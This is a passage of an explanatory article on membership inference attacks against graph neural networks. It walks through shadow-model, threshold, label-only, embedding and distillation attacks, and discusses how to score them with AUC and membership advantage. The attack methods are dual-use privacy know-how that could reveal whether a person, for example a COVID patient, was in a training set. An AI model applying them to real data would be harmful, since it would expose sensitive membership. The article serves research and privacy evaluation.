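# Membership inference attacks on graph neural networks, and how differential privacy lowers their success

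## What does it mean to infer that a node was in the training graph?

In a membership inference attack, someone uses a trained machine-learning model to try to find out whether a particular record was in its training data. When the data form a network, such as people linked by their contacts or papers linked by citations, the model is often a graph neural network (GNN), and the record is one node. Differential privacy, the best-known defence with a mathematical guarantee, limits how much any one unit of data can change the outcome of training.

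Olatunji, Nejdl and Khosla (2021), in *Membership Inference Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, give the example of a researcher who has a list of people infected with COVID-19 and wants to know what contributed to their infections. She adds the friendships among them and trains a GNN on the resulting graph. Everyone in the graph was infected, so anyone who can tell who was in it learns who had COVID-19, even if the model uses no medical information.

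The example is hypothetical, but real projects come close to it. In *COVID-19 infection inference with graph neural networks* (2023), Song, Park and colleagues trained GNNs to predict whether a confirmed case would lead to further infections. They used contact-tracing records from the Korean city of Incheon, covering 1,678 people in 183 separate infection networks. Learning that someone is in those data amounts to learning their diagnosis. Anonymization and restricted access protect the records, but a released model might still reveal information about them.

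Membership is sensitive whenever the reason for selection is sensitive. Yıldırım and Khosla (2026), in *Bayesian Membership Privacy for Graph Neural Networks*, imagine a social platform that trains a mental-health classifier on users it has privately flagged as vulnerable. Anyone who learns that a user was in the training set also learns that the platform flagged them. Absence can be just as revealing. If a company trains a model on the employees it has shortlisted for leadership, finding out that an employee was not in the training set reveals that the company passed them over. Lassila, Östman and colleagues (2025) note in *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* that the European Data Protection Board cites membership inference in its guidance on when a model counts as anonymous.

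Much of the experimental work uses public citation graphs, where a paper's presence in the training set is not sensitive. These experiments measure how well an attack works, but the harm it could cause depends on the application.

### How a GNN makes a prediction

A graph consists of nodes and edges, and each edge joins two nodes. Every node has features, a list of numbers that describe it, and some nodes have a known label, the category they belong to. Node classification means predicting the missing labels. In Cora, a common benchmark in this literature, the nodes are 2,708 research papers and the edges are citations. Each paper's features record which of 1,433 words occur in it, and its label is one of seven subjects.

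An ordinary classifier would use only each paper's own words. A GNN also uses information from neighbouring papers, through a step called message passing. One simple version, from Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec's *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (2017), averages a node's features with those of its neighbours, multiplies the average by learned weights, and applies a non-linear function.

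Suppose four people, A, B, C and D, reported 2, 6, 4 and 0 symptoms, and this count is each person's only feature. A met B, C and D, who never met one another. The training graph contained A, B and C but not D. The task is to predict whether a person passed the infection on.

One round of averaging gives A the value (2 + 6 + 4) / 3 = 4. Suppose the trained model gives the class "passed it on" a score equal to the value minus 3, and always gives the class "did not" a score of 0. A's scores are then 1 and 0. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1, here e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 0.73 and e⁰ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 0.27. This pair of probabilities is A's posterior. In the usual version of the attack, the attacker has only black-box access, meaning they can submit queries and collect posteriors but can't inspect the model's weights.

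Real GNNs have many features, matrices of weights and, typically, two rounds of message passing. A second round would bring in the contacts of A's contacts, and a model with L rounds uses everything within L steps, or "hops", of the node. The averaging rule also varies. The graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, scales each neighbour's contribution by how many edges each of the two nodes has.

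Now keep the toy model exactly as it is and ask it about A again, with different edges in the query:

| Edges supplied | Value computed for A | Posterior: passed it on / did not |
|---|---|---|
| A–B and A–C, as in training | (2 + 6 + 4) / 3 = 4 | 0.73 / 0.27 |
| A–B, A–C and A–D | (2 + 6 + 4 + 0) / 4 = 3 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| None | 2 | 0.27 / 0.73 |

The person and the model are the same in every row, but the predicted class changes between the first row and the last. So it makes little sense to speak of "A's posterior" without saying which edges came with the query. Khosla (2026), in *Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks*, accounts for this by defining the model's input as a node together with its neighbourhood and the features of the nodes there. Khosla also trained a GCN on half of Cora and compared queries that included all the edges with queries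 that included none. The posteriors of the same nodes differed widely.

In *Node-Level Membership Inference Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*, He, Wen and colleagues (2021) call a query without edges a 0-hop query, as opposed to a 2-hop query, which includes the surrounding subgraph. They found that a GNN given only a node's own features still classified better than an ordinary neural network that ignores the graph. An attacker who knows nothing about a person's contacts can therefore still get a usable posterior.

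Olatunji and colleagues point out that even when an attacker does know a node's contacts, and the node was in the training graph, the model may have trained on a different neighbourhood. When Khosla drew a random tenth of Cora's papers as a training graph, the average paper kept 0.32 edges, compared with 3.90 in the full graph. Anyone who queries such a model with the full graph is therefore supplying mostly edges that were not used in training.

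### Members and non-members

The definition itself is short. A node is a member if it was in the graph that trained the target model, the model under attack, and a non-member if it was not. In the example A, B and C are members and D is a non-member. Lassila and colleagues write this as a single bit, m = 1 or m = 0, and describe the attack as a game:

1. A challenger draws a subgraph from a larger graph, keeping the edges between the chosen nodes, and trains a GNN on it.
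2. The challenger flips a fair coin to decide whether to pick a member or a non-member, and picks one at random.
3. The attacker receives the larger graph, the chosen node and black-box access to the model, and guesses the bit.

The attacker already has the person's features and contacts, and in this version everybody else's too. They don't know which people the challenger drew, and in the patient example, learning that someone was drawn reveals their diagnosis. Lassila and colleagues acknowledge that access to the full graph makes the attacker strong, but defend it as a suitable worst case for testing a model's privacy. Khosla expects real attackers to fall somewhere between full knowledge of the graph and none, with a partial or noisy picture of who is connected to whom. The attacker also needs a way to turn a posterior into a guess, which usually means practising on imitations of the target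 model, known as shadow models.

A correct guess doesn't always show that the model leaked anything. Contact tracers start from known cases and follow contacts outwards, a procedure called snowball sampling, so people with many contacts are more likely to end up in the sample. An attacker who knows this can guess that well-connected people are members without querying the model. The fair coin in the game makes members and non-members equally likely overall, but a person with fifty contacts is still more likely to be a member than a person with few.

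Yıldırım and Khosla separate the two sources of knowledge with Bayes' rule. The odds that a node is a member, once the attacker has seen the model's output, are the prior odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio:

odds after = (chance of selection / chance of non-selection) × (probability of the output if the node is a member / probability of the output if it is not)

Only the second factor measures what the model's output reveals about membership. Suppose someone had an 80% chance of being selected for the training graph, so the prior odds are 4 to 1. If the output is equally probable whether or not they were selected, the second factor is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1. An attacker who guesses "member" will then be right four times in five without learning anything from the model.

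Two attacks with similar names target edges and whole graphs rather than single nodes. In edge inference, the attacker wants to know whether an edge joined two particular nodes in the training graph, as in *Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks* (2020), by He, Jia and colleagues. In graph-level inference, the model classifies whole graphs, such as molecules, and the attacker wants to know whether a particular graph was among its training examples. *Adapting Membership Inference Attacks to GNN for Graph Classification* (2021) describes this attack.

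### When test nodes take part in training

So far, D has been outside the training graph. This is the inductive setting, in which the training graph contains only the training nodes and the edges among them, so membership is unambiguous. The model must later handle new nodes. Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec designed GraphSAGE for services where new nodes appear all the time, such as new posts on Reddit.

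Early GNNs used the transductive setting, in which the training graph includes the nodes whose labels the model has to predict. Kipf and Welling, for example, trained their GCN on the whole of Cora at once, using every citation and the features of all 2,708 papers, but only 20 labels per subject, or 140 in all. The loss, the measure of error that training reduces, covered only those 140 papers. The other papers, whose labels the model had to predict, affected training only through message passing.

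If D is added to the toy graph with its edge to A but no label, A's average during training is 3 instead of 4. In a model with one weight, training on A's label changes the weight by an amount proportional to (p − y) × z, where p is the predicted probability, y is the true label (1 or 0) and z is the average. Both p and z depend on D's symptoms, so D helps to set the weight even though training never uses D's label. It is therefore unclear whether D should count as a member.

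Researchers don't quite agree on what makes a node a member. He and colleagues, in their node-level paper, treat any node in the training graph as a member, and so set the transductive case aside as trivial. A transductive model can only make predictions for nodes in the graph that trained it, so every node an attacker could ask about is a member. Yıldırım and Khosla doubt that presence in the graph is the right test. They call node membership "ill-defined" in this setting, since all the nodes are in the input and only some have labels.

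Niu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Transductive Defense*, instead test for "label membership", meaning whether training used the node's label. That question has a definite answer that isn't trivial. When they trained a GCN on Cora transductively, its loss on the labelled training nodes stayed well below its loss on the test nodes throughout training, a sort of difference that an attacker can exploit.

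The choice of definition affects what a successful attack discloses. In *AI modeling for outbreak prediction* (2025), Donabauer, Rath and colleagues used records of 8,372 patients at a German university hospital to predict who carried a type of antibiotic-resistant bacteria. One of their two models was transductive and placed all the patients in a single graph, where 247 had a positive label, 801 had a negative one and more than 7,300 had no known status. The unlabelled patients were in the graph, but the training loss did not include them. If membership means presence in the graph, inferring it discloses that someone stayed on one of the selected wards in 2019. If it means that training used the person's label, inferring it discloses that the hospital had tested them for the bacteria. A patient might reasonably want to keep either fact private.

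Lassila and colleagues set aside the transductive case because the data holder mostly uses such a model in-house, to fill in its own missing labels, so they see no significant privacy concern. This reasoning holds only as long as the outputs stay in-house. In the link-stealing paper, He and colleagues describe a social network that hires another company to build a fake-account detector and sends that company predictions for debugging. They also note that a transductive model needs only a node's ID to return a posterior. If the graph consists of infected patients, a system that answers a query about a named person has already confirmed that the person is in it, so an attack that is trivial to carry out can still do harm.

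Most research on node-level attacks nevertheless uses the inductive setting, where the model returns a posterior for both A and D. The attacker has to use these posteriors to tell which node was in the training graph.

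## How is the attack carried out?

The attacker has to learn how posteriors for training nodes tend to differ from those for other nodes, usually with a shadow model, because neither A's posterior nor D's shows on its own which of them was in the training graph.

### The membership experiment

In the game that Lassila and colleagues describe, the attacker has the whole graph. Khosla defines a more general experiment, in which the attacker may know only some of the edges. A sampling strategy S first draws a training graph of n nodes from the full graph. The training, the coin flip and the choice of a node v are then the same as in the game. The attacker receives v's features and label, its neighbourhood up to L hops away, and the features of the nodes in that neighbourhood. The neighbourhood is taken from the graph as the attacker knows it. The attacker uses this input and access to the model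 to guess whether v was a member.

The edges the attacker knows are therefore part of the experimental setup. If an attacker knows that A met C, but not that A met B or D, they would query the toy model with only the edge A–C. The model would average 2 and 4 to get 3 and return 0.50 / 0.50, even though A's average in the training graph was 4. The sampling strategy also matters, because an attack that works when S picks nodes at random may do better or worse with snowball sampling.

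### From shadow model to guess

In 2021 He and colleagues and Olatunji and colleagues both attacked GNNs with the same three-stage procedure.

The attacker first trains a shadow model on a graph of their own, ideally of the same kind as the target's, with features, edges and labels. They split its nodes in two, train a GNN on one part and hold back the other. He and colleagues simulated this on Cora by giving half of the papers to the target model's owner and the other half to the attacker, so the two training graphs had no papers in common. Each side trained on half of its share, about 677 papers.

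In the standard version, the attacker also knows the target's architecture and training settings. Olatunji and colleagues at first had the attacker query the target about every shadow training node and use the outputs as labels, so that the shadow model would imitate the target closely. The attack worked about as well with the nodes' true labels, so an attacker can train the shadow model without querying the target.

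In the second stage, the attacker trains the attack model. They query the shadow model about every node in their graph and label each posterior "member" or "non-member", which they can do correctly because they made the split. They then use the labelled posteriors to train a small neural network that takes a posterior and returns a membership score. Olatunji and colleagues gave this network the whole posterior, while He and colleagues gave it only the two largest probabilities, in order. This stage requires no further knowledge of the target.

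The attacker needs to know something about the person they are after only in the third stage. They query the target model with that person's features, and with the person's contacts if they know them, then pass the resulting posterior to the attack model. The attack relies on the assumption that the target model's posteriors differ between members and non-members in the same way as the shadow model's do.

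Khosla does not make this assumption and trains the attack model directly on the target's own posteriors, with the true membership of 10%, 20%, 50% or 80% of the nodes revealed. The attack model also receives each node's loss, which depends on the true label. This setup prevents the quality of a shadow model from distorting a study of graph structure. Few outsiders would have such a list of members, so the results measure how much the posteriors disclose rather than how much a typical attacker could extract.

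### Which edges to send with the query

Olatunji and colleagues distinguish two settings by which edges are available at query time. In TSTF ("train on subgraph, test on full"), the attacker has the whole graph, including edges between members and non-members, but doesn't know which part was used to train the target model. In TSTS ("train on subgraph, test on subgraph"), no edges join members to non-members, so the training graph is a separate piece of the graph, and the attacker doesn't know which piece.

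In TSTS, a query about a member includes exactly the neighbourhood that the model trained on, so Olatunji and colleagues expected the attack to be easier than in TSTF. It succeeded about as often as in TSTF on the citation graphs Cora and CiteSeer, and less often on the much larger Flickr graph.

He et al. compared attacks that use 0-hop queries, which contain no edges, with attacks that use 2-hop queries. They also built a combined attack that uses the posteriors from both queries. The accuracies below are for GraphSAGE, with equal numbers of members and non-members, so guessing would score 0.5. Cora-full is a larger version of Cora, and LastFM is a social network of music listeners.

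| Dataset | 0-hop attack | 2-hop attack | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.754 | 0.671 | 0.767 |
| CiteSeer | 0.791 | 0.700 | 0.801 |
| Cora-full | 0.754 | 0.723 | 0.767 |
| LastFM | 0.686 | 0.637 | 0.687 |

He and colleagues found that the attack that uses less information did better than the 2-hop attack on all four datasets and on the two other architectures they tested, even though 2-hop queries give more accurate classifications. When they examined the errors, they found that both attacks recognised members about equally often, but the 2-hop attack mistook more non-members for members.

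They explain that a non-member's neighbourhood may contain members. When the model averages those members' features into the non-member's value, the posterior can look like a member's. For example, a 0-hop query about D, a non-member, uses only D's own symptoms, but a 2-hop query also brings in A, B and C, who were all in the training graph.

An attacker who knows a person's contacts can send both queries, but this added at most 1.3 percentage points to the 0-hop result against GraphSAGE. Even that gain may not be reliable. When Lassila and colleagues re-ran attacks of this type on a GCN trained on Cora, the 0-hop version reached an AUC of 0.69 (guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1), while the combined version reached only 0.64. However, their combined version dropped half of the edges at random, which may have weakened it.

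Khosla's experiments suggest that which queries give the strongest attack depends on how the training nodes were sampled. When they were chosen at random, queries with all the edges often gave the weakest attack, in line with the results of He and colleagues, who also split their nodes at random. With snowball sampling on Cora and on PubMed, a citation graph of diabetes papers, queries with all the edges could give a stronger attack than queries with none. Overall, the attack did best in a third setting, equivalent to TSTS, which kept the edges among members and the edges among non-members but removed those between the two groups. For GCNs on Cora, restoring the removed edges made the attack much weaker. Olatunji and colleagues had found little difference between these two settings on the same dataset, so it is still unclear how much an attacker gains from knowing the exact training neighbourhood.

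### When the attacker has the wrong data or the wrong architecture

A hospital's contact network is private, and an attacker may have nothing like it to train a shadow model on. He and colleagues tested this by training the shadow model on one dataset and attacking a target trained on another. Both models were GraphSAGE, and the attack was the combined one:

| Shadow model trained on | Target: Cora | Target: CiteSeer | Target: Cora-full | Target: LastFM |
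|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.767 | 0.791 | 0.721 | 0.696 |
| CiteSeer | 0.775 | 0.801 | 0.736 | 0.693 |
| Cora-full | 0.715 | 0.764 | 0.767 | 0.643 |
| LastFM | 0.743 | 0.773 | 0.705 | 0.687 |

Using the wrong data lowered the attacker's accuracy by at most about six percentage points, and in three cases accuracy was slightly higher than with the right data. An attacker with only a social network could still tell members from non-members in a citation graph 74% of the time. This is less surprising because the attack model receives only the two largest probabilities from each query, and no information about papers or music listeners. Only the typical pattern of confidence on members and non-members has to be similar in both datasets.

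Olatunji and colleagues ran a similar test, with Cora as the target's data and CiteSeer as the attacker's. Cora has seven classes and CiteSeer has six, so the researchers kept the same number of top probabilities from each posterior and sorted them. Precision, the share of nodes labelled as members that are members, did not fall, and it rose by 8% for graph attention networks (GATs). Recall, the share of all members that the attack finds, fell by 13% for GCNs and 16% for GATs, and stayed the same for GraphSAGE.

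Not knowing the target model's architecture also makes little difference. On Cora, the accuracy of He and colleagues' attack on GraphSAGE fell from 0.767 to 0.759 when the shadow model was a graph isomorphism network (GIN) and to 0.742 when it was a GAT. Olatunji and colleagues concluded that a GCN is good enough as a shadow model for any target, although their attack on GraphSAGE was considerably weaker on Cora and CiteSeer when the shadow model had a different architecture.

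In all these tests, however, the same researchers trained both the target and the shadow model on public benchmarks. A real target may have been trained very differently from any shadow model the attacker would think to train.

### Thresholds, and comparing a node with itself

The simplest attack needs no shadow model. Models tend to be more confident about nodes they were trained on, so the attacker can call every node with a confident posterior a member. One measure of confidence is the largest probability in the posterior. Another is entropy, the sum of −p log₂ p over the classes, which is 0 bits when one class has probability 1 and highest when all classes are equally likely. An attacker using entropy calls a node a member if its entropy is below some threshold. With two classes, both measures rank nodes in the same order of confidence.

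In *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Graph Embedding*, Duddu, Boutet and Shejwalkar (2020) attacked GraphSAGE by classing a node as a training member if the model's largest output probability for it exceeded a threshold. This attack was right for 78% of nodes on Cora, 64% on CiteSeer and 61% on PubMed, while their shadow-model attack was right for 62%, 61% and 56%. They point out that the threshold attack uses the target's own outputs, while the shadow attack depends on how well the shadow model imitates the target, and that they could train only one shadow model on their limited data. The comparison may favour the threshold attack, though, because they tried a range of thresholds to find a suitable one, and an attacker can pick the most accurate threshold only by already knowing the membership of some nodes.

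An entropy threshold can also mistake a node that is easy to classify for a member. If the attacker queries the toy model about D with the edge to A, D's average is (0 + 2) / 2 = 1. D's posterior is then 0.12 for "passed it on" and 0.88 for "did not", with an entropy of 0.53 bits. A's posterior with the training edges is 0.73 / 0.27, with an entropy of 0.84 bits. A threshold of 0.7 bits would wrongly label D a member and A a non-member. D's entropy is lower because D lies further from the boundary between the classes.

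The remedy is to compare the target's confidence about a node with the confidence that other models have about the same node. BASE, one of the two attacks that Lassila and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this with a short formula. Let p be the probability that the target gives to the node's true label, and let q be the average probability that a set of shadow models gives to it. If membership and non-membership are equally likely beforehand, BASE estimates the probability of membership as

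(p / q) / (1 + p / q)

An easy node with p = 0.95 and q = 0.94 has a ratio of 1.01 and an estimate of 0.50, so the target's high confidence is almost no evidence of membership. A hard node with p = 0.60 and q = 0.30 has a ratio of 2 and an estimate of 0.67. A plain threshold on p would have ranked the easy node above the hard one.

Their other attack, G-BASE, extends the formula to graphs. A node in the training graph affects how well the model fits both that node and its neighbours. If A was in the training graph, for example, the model learned to fit B and C with A connected to them. G-BASE therefore also measures how much the neighbours' losses change when the node is present. The attacker doesn't know which neighbours were members, so G-BASE draws several possible sets of members and averages the estimates from all the sets.

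Lassila and colleagues compared these attacks with a 0-hop attack model of the older kind and with LiRA, an attack designed for data without edges. LiRA asks whether the target's confidence fits better with shadow models that trained on the node or with shadow models that didn't. With eight shadow models, the AUCs were:

| Attack | Cora (GCN) | PubMed (GraphSAGE) | Flickr (GCN) |
|---|---|---|---|
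| 0-hop attack model | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| LiRA | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| BASE | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| G-BASE | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

On the two larger graphs, the older attack did no better than guessing, while G-BASE did better than guessing against the same models. LiRA outperformed G-BASE on Cora, where its AUC rose to 0.89 with 128 shadow models. Lassila and colleagues regard attacks on that scale as proofs of concept, since training so many shadow models on a large graph is often infeasible. G-BASE is also demanding, because the attacker needs the full graph and the true labels.

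The 0.50 on Flickr is hard to reconcile with the AUC of 0.82 that Olatunji and colleagues reported in 2021 against a GCN on the same dataset, even after adding noise to the posteriors, though too little to change any predicted label. Different training choices are a plausible reason. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Node-Level Graph Neural Networks*, Conti, Picek and colleagues (2022) also failed to reproduce some of the 2021 accuracies, which they attributed partly to differences in architecture, training and sampling. An attack's score on one trained model therefore may not hold for another model with the same name and dataset.

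### When the model returns only a label

A model's owner could try to stop these attacks by publishing only the predicted class, without the probabilities. He et al. tested this defence by running the combined attack on just the predicted classes from the 0-hop and 2-hop queries. The attack's accuracy on Cora-full fell from 0.767 to 0.537.

Conti and colleagues avoid the need for the posterior by querying the model many times about the same node. The attacker sets a share of the node's features to their largest or smallest possible value and records whether the model still predicts the right label. The attacker does this first without any edges, then with the node's direct neighbors supplied, removing the edges to them one at a time. The attacker also records how often the model classifies the neighbors correctly. These records, together with the node's true label and its number of neighbors,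 replace the posterior as input to the attack model. The most informative entry was whether the model still predicted the right label when all of the node's features had their minimum value but all of its edges remained.

Against models with little overfitting, the label-only attack was right for 56% to 61% of nodes. On PubMed with a GCN, it reached 0.596, while four posterior-based attacks that Conti and colleagues rebuilt from the 2021 papers all stayed below 0.51. On Cora_ML, a variant of Cora, the best of those four reached 0.693, compared with 0.613 for the label-only attack.

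The label-only attacker knows each node's true label, which the posterior-based attackers did not use, so the PubMed result does not show that labels disclose more than probabilities. An attacker who knows the true labels can call every correctly classified node a member and every other node a non-member. On Cora_ML, where the GCN classified 95.1% of its training nodes and 76.3% of other nodes correctly, this rule would be right about 59% of the time, and the repeated queries add little to that. On PubMed the rule would be right only 52% of the time, so the repeated queries account for most of the attack's success there.

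This attack also works when the shadow data and the target's training data come from different datasets. For each of the four target datasets tested, the most successful shadow data came from a different dataset. Against a target trained on Cora_ML, for example, shadow data from PubMed gave the attack an accuracy of 0.679.

Dai and Lu (2025) apply the same idea to graph-level inference in *Graph-Level Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Graph Neural Networks*. They perturb a graph's features and check how stable the predicted label is. The attack's accuracy reaches up to 0.825, which isn't comparable with the figures for single nodes.

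### Embeddings and distilled models

Some attackers see a GNN's node embeddings as well as its final output. An embedding is a list of numbers that summarises a node and its surroundings, which the GNN computes before the class probabilities. Organisations sometimes release embeddings for others to use, and participants in federated learning, where several parties train a model together, may see them during training. Duddu and colleagues call an attack on embeddings white-box, although the attacker doesn't need the model's weights.

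The attacker trains a network to compress each embedding into a single number and rebuild the embedding from that number as accurately as possible. A clustering algorithm then sorts the numbers into two groups. The attacker doesn't need a shadow model, but must know a few members and non-members to tell which group is which. Across four architectures, the attack beat guessing by 20–36% on PubMed, 7–17% on CiteSeer and 4–7% on Cora. The order was reversed for attacks that used posteriors, where PubMed was the hardest to attack. A dataset that seems safe behind a black-box interface may therefore be exposed once someone publishes its embeddings.

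Other attackers have no access to the GNN itself. Because GNNs are slow on large graphs, companies may use one as a "teacher" for a simpler "student" network that works from a node's features alone. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's posteriors, a process called knowledge distillation. Some developers also hope that distillation protects privacy, since they can release the student and keep the teacher private. *Unveiling Graph Copycats* (Agbaje, Anjum and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a student's outputs reveal who was in the teacher's training graph.

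In Agbaje and colleagues' first scenario, the teacher and student train on the same private graph. The attacker trains their own network on similar data, without a teacher, and compares its posteriors with the student's. With GCN teachers, the attack's AUC was 0.96 on Cora and 0.97 on CiteSeer and PubMed. Without the comparison network, the AUC on Cora dropped to 0.13, which Agbaje and colleagues use to stress how much that network matters. But an AUC of 0.13 means that the attack ranked most members below most non-members, so an attacker who noticed could reverse the ranking and get 0.87. The student's posteriors therefore seem to hold a strong signal even without the comparison. Since this student also trained on the members, some of the leakage may come from its own training rather than from the teacher.

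Their second scenario removes that possibility by training the student on a different graph from the teacher's. For both the student and the comparison network, the attacker now subtracts the highest score among the other classes from the true class's score, then takes the difference between the two results. Another model predicts a threshold for each node that only a small share of non-members would exceed. The attacker calls a node a member only if its difference reaches that threshold.

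When set to wrongly accuse 1% of non-members, this attack reached a precision of 0.9014 on CiteSeer and 0.89 on a Facebook graph, meaning that about 90% of its accusations were correct. If members and non-members were equally numerous, the CiteSeer figure would correspond to finding about 9% of the members. If only one candidate in ten were a member, about half of the same attack's accusations would be correct.

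## How is the attack scored, and what does an AUC of 0.5 mean?

The results so far use several measures of success. The 0.79 that He and colleagues reported on CiteSeer is accuracy, the share of nodes the attack classified correctly, whereas the 0.69 that Lassila and colleagues reported on Cora is an AUC. Both measures start from a membership score for every node, but accuracy also depends on the cutoff the attacker chooses to separate members from non-members.

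### From scores to a curve

Suppose an attack model has scored eight people, four members and four non-members. The attacker picks a threshold and calls everyone who reaches it a member. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack calls members, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it calls members. As the threshold falls, it takes in one more person at each step:

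| Threshold | Person with this score | TPR | FPR | TPR − FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Member | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | Member | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | Non-member | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | Member | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | Non-member | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | Non-member | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.3 | Member | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | Non-member | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR. It starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is too high for anyone to reach, and ends in the top right corner, where the attack flags everyone as a member. In this example, it goes up by a quarter for each member and right by a quarter for each non-member. An attack that guesses at random flags members and non-members at the same rate, so on average its curve follows the diagonal. A perfect attack's curve runs straight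 up the left edge and then along the top.

The AUC is the area under this curve. In the example, the area consists of four columns, each 0.25 wide, with heights of 0.50, 0.75, 0.75 and 1, so the AUC is 0.75.

Counting pairs gives the same number. Four members and four non-members make 16 pairs. The members with 0.9 and 0.8 each outscore all four non-members, the one with 0.6 outscores three, and the one with 0.3 outscores one. That is 12 of 16 pairs, or 0.75. The two methods agree because each column belongs to one non-member, and its height is the share of members who outscored that non-member. The AUC is therefore the chance that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member. A tie counts as half a pair, so an attack that gives everyone the same score has an AUC of 0.5.

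### Accuracy and membership advantage

Accuracy is misleading when members are rare. If one candidate in a hundred is a member, an attack that labels every candidate a non-member is 99% accurate but finds no members. The TPR is computed only on members and the FPR only on non-members, so the ROC curve and the AUC don't depend on the proportion of members. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on members and the accuracy on non-members, also avoids this problem, but it depends on the threshold. An attacker who sets the threshold using a shadow model may set it badly for the target model, even if the attack ranks the candidates well.

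A good ranking doesn't guarantee reliable accusations, however. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) gives the formula for precision when a share p of the candidates are members:

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

With a threshold of 0.6, the example attack has a precision of 75% if half of the candidates are members. If only 1% are members, the precision falls to 3%, although the AUC is still 0.75.

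The last column of the table shows the membership advantage, TPR minus FPR. With equal numbers of members and non-members, accuracy equals (1 + advantage) / 2, so the accuracy of 0.79 on CiteSeer corresponds to an advantage of 0.58. Khosla reports the largest advantage over all thresholds, the greatest vertical distance between the ROC curve and the diagonal. In the example, the attack reaches its largest advantage, 0.50, at thresholds of both 0.8 and 0.6. An attacker might still strongly prefer one of them, because the attack labels no non-members as members at 0.8 but mislabels a quarter of them at 0.6.

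If the largest advantage is J, the AUC can't exceed 0.5 + J − J²/2. An attack whose advantage never rises above 0.02 therefore has an AUC of at most 0.52. However, an AUC near 0.5 doesn't guarantee a small advantage, because the ROC curve can run above the diagonal in one part and below it in another.

Grendár (2025) gives an example of this in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, with two normal distributions, both centred on 0, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 3. The AUC is 0.5, but if the members' scores had the wider distribution, a threshold of 0.3 would flag 46% of members and only about 0.1% of non-members. An attacker who also flagged everyone below −0.3 would flag 92% of members and 0.3% of non-members.

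An AUC of 0.5 means that one attack scores a random member above a random non-member half the time. Members and non-members may still have different score distributions, and another attack may still succeed, as G-BASE did on PubMed. Differential privacy, by contrast, limits the ROC curve of every possible attack.

### When does 0.52 differ from chance?

An attack that guesses will rarely score exactly 0.5 on a finite set of nodes. Under pure guessing every order of the nodes is equally likely, which makes it possible to calculate how far the AUC will typically stray. Dowding and Haufe (2017) give the result in *Powerful statistical inference for nested data using sufficient summary statistics*. With m members and n non-members, the AUC has a mean of 0.5 and a standard error of

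√((m + n + 1) / (12mn))

For the eight people above, this is 0.22, so their AUC of 0.75 is weak evidence of anything. A guesser would put at least 12 of the 16 pairs in the right order 17% of the time. Larger groups narrow the range:

| Members | Non-members | Standard error | Range that contains 95% of guessing attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.041 | 0.420–0.580 |
| 677 | 677 | 0.016 | 0.469–0.531 |
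| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.475–0.525 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.492–0.508 |
| 50 | 1,950 | 0.041 | 0.419–0.581 |

With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, an AUC of 0.52 is about 1.5 standard errors above chance, which is compatible with guessing. With 10,000 of each, it is almost five standard errors above, and guessing is no longer a plausible explanation. An AUC of 0.52 becomes significant at the usual 5% level with about 1,600 of each. The second row matches the size of the experiment on Cora by He and colleagues, where an AUC of 0.52 would mean little. The last row has 2,000 nodes in total, like the third, but its standard error is three times as large because so few of the nodes are members.

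These ranges are probably too narrow for graphs. The formula treats the scores as independent, but with 2-hop queries, neighbours' scores are likely to be related. The formula also ignores variation between trained models. Khosla therefore drew five training graphs for each setting and ran the attack three times on each. A researcher who tries twenty attacks and reports the best one also needs a stricter test, since about one in twenty attacks that only guess will fall outside the 95% range.

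A score slightly below 0.5 is usually due to chance, as is one slightly above it. With 1,000 nodes in each group, 0.49 is less than one standard error from 0.5, so it doesn't show that the model is more private than one with a score of 0.50. A score far below 0.5, such as the AUC of 0.13 against distilled models, is evidence of leakage because an attacker can reverse the ranking. An AUC of 0 means that the attack ranked every non-member above every member, so *A Critical Review* is wrong to give 0 as the score of random classification.

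Reversing the ranking is fair only if the attacker could have known to do so beforehand. If an evaluator always reports whichever direction scores higher, random guessing on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members will have an average AUC of 0.51. The largest membership advantage has a similar bias because the evaluator picks the best threshold after seeing the results. For groups of this size, the largest advantage from guessing would average about 0.03 and never be negative.

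### What an AUC near 0.5 can hide

Suppose an attack identifies 1% of members with certainty, and gives the other 99% scores that look just like those of non-members. The identified members win every pair and the rest win half of theirs, so the AUC is

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505

If there are 1,000 members, the attack has exposed ten of them without wrongly flagging any non-members. Its TPR is 1% at an FPR of zero. The largest membership advantage is only 0.01, so that measure also makes the attack look nearly harmless.

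With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, an AUC of 0.505 is well within the range of guessing. It would take about 25,600 nodes in each group for that AUC to be significant. Yet the top of the ranking shows that the attack works, because the ten highest scores all belong to members, which would happen by luck about once in a thousand times.

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) use examples like this one to argue against average measures. They compare two hypothetical attacks. One is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses about the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about every user. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first is useful to an attacker. Carlini and colleagues put the AUC of an attack that confidently identifies 0.1% of members at about 51%. The calculation above gives 50.05%, which strengthens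 their argument.

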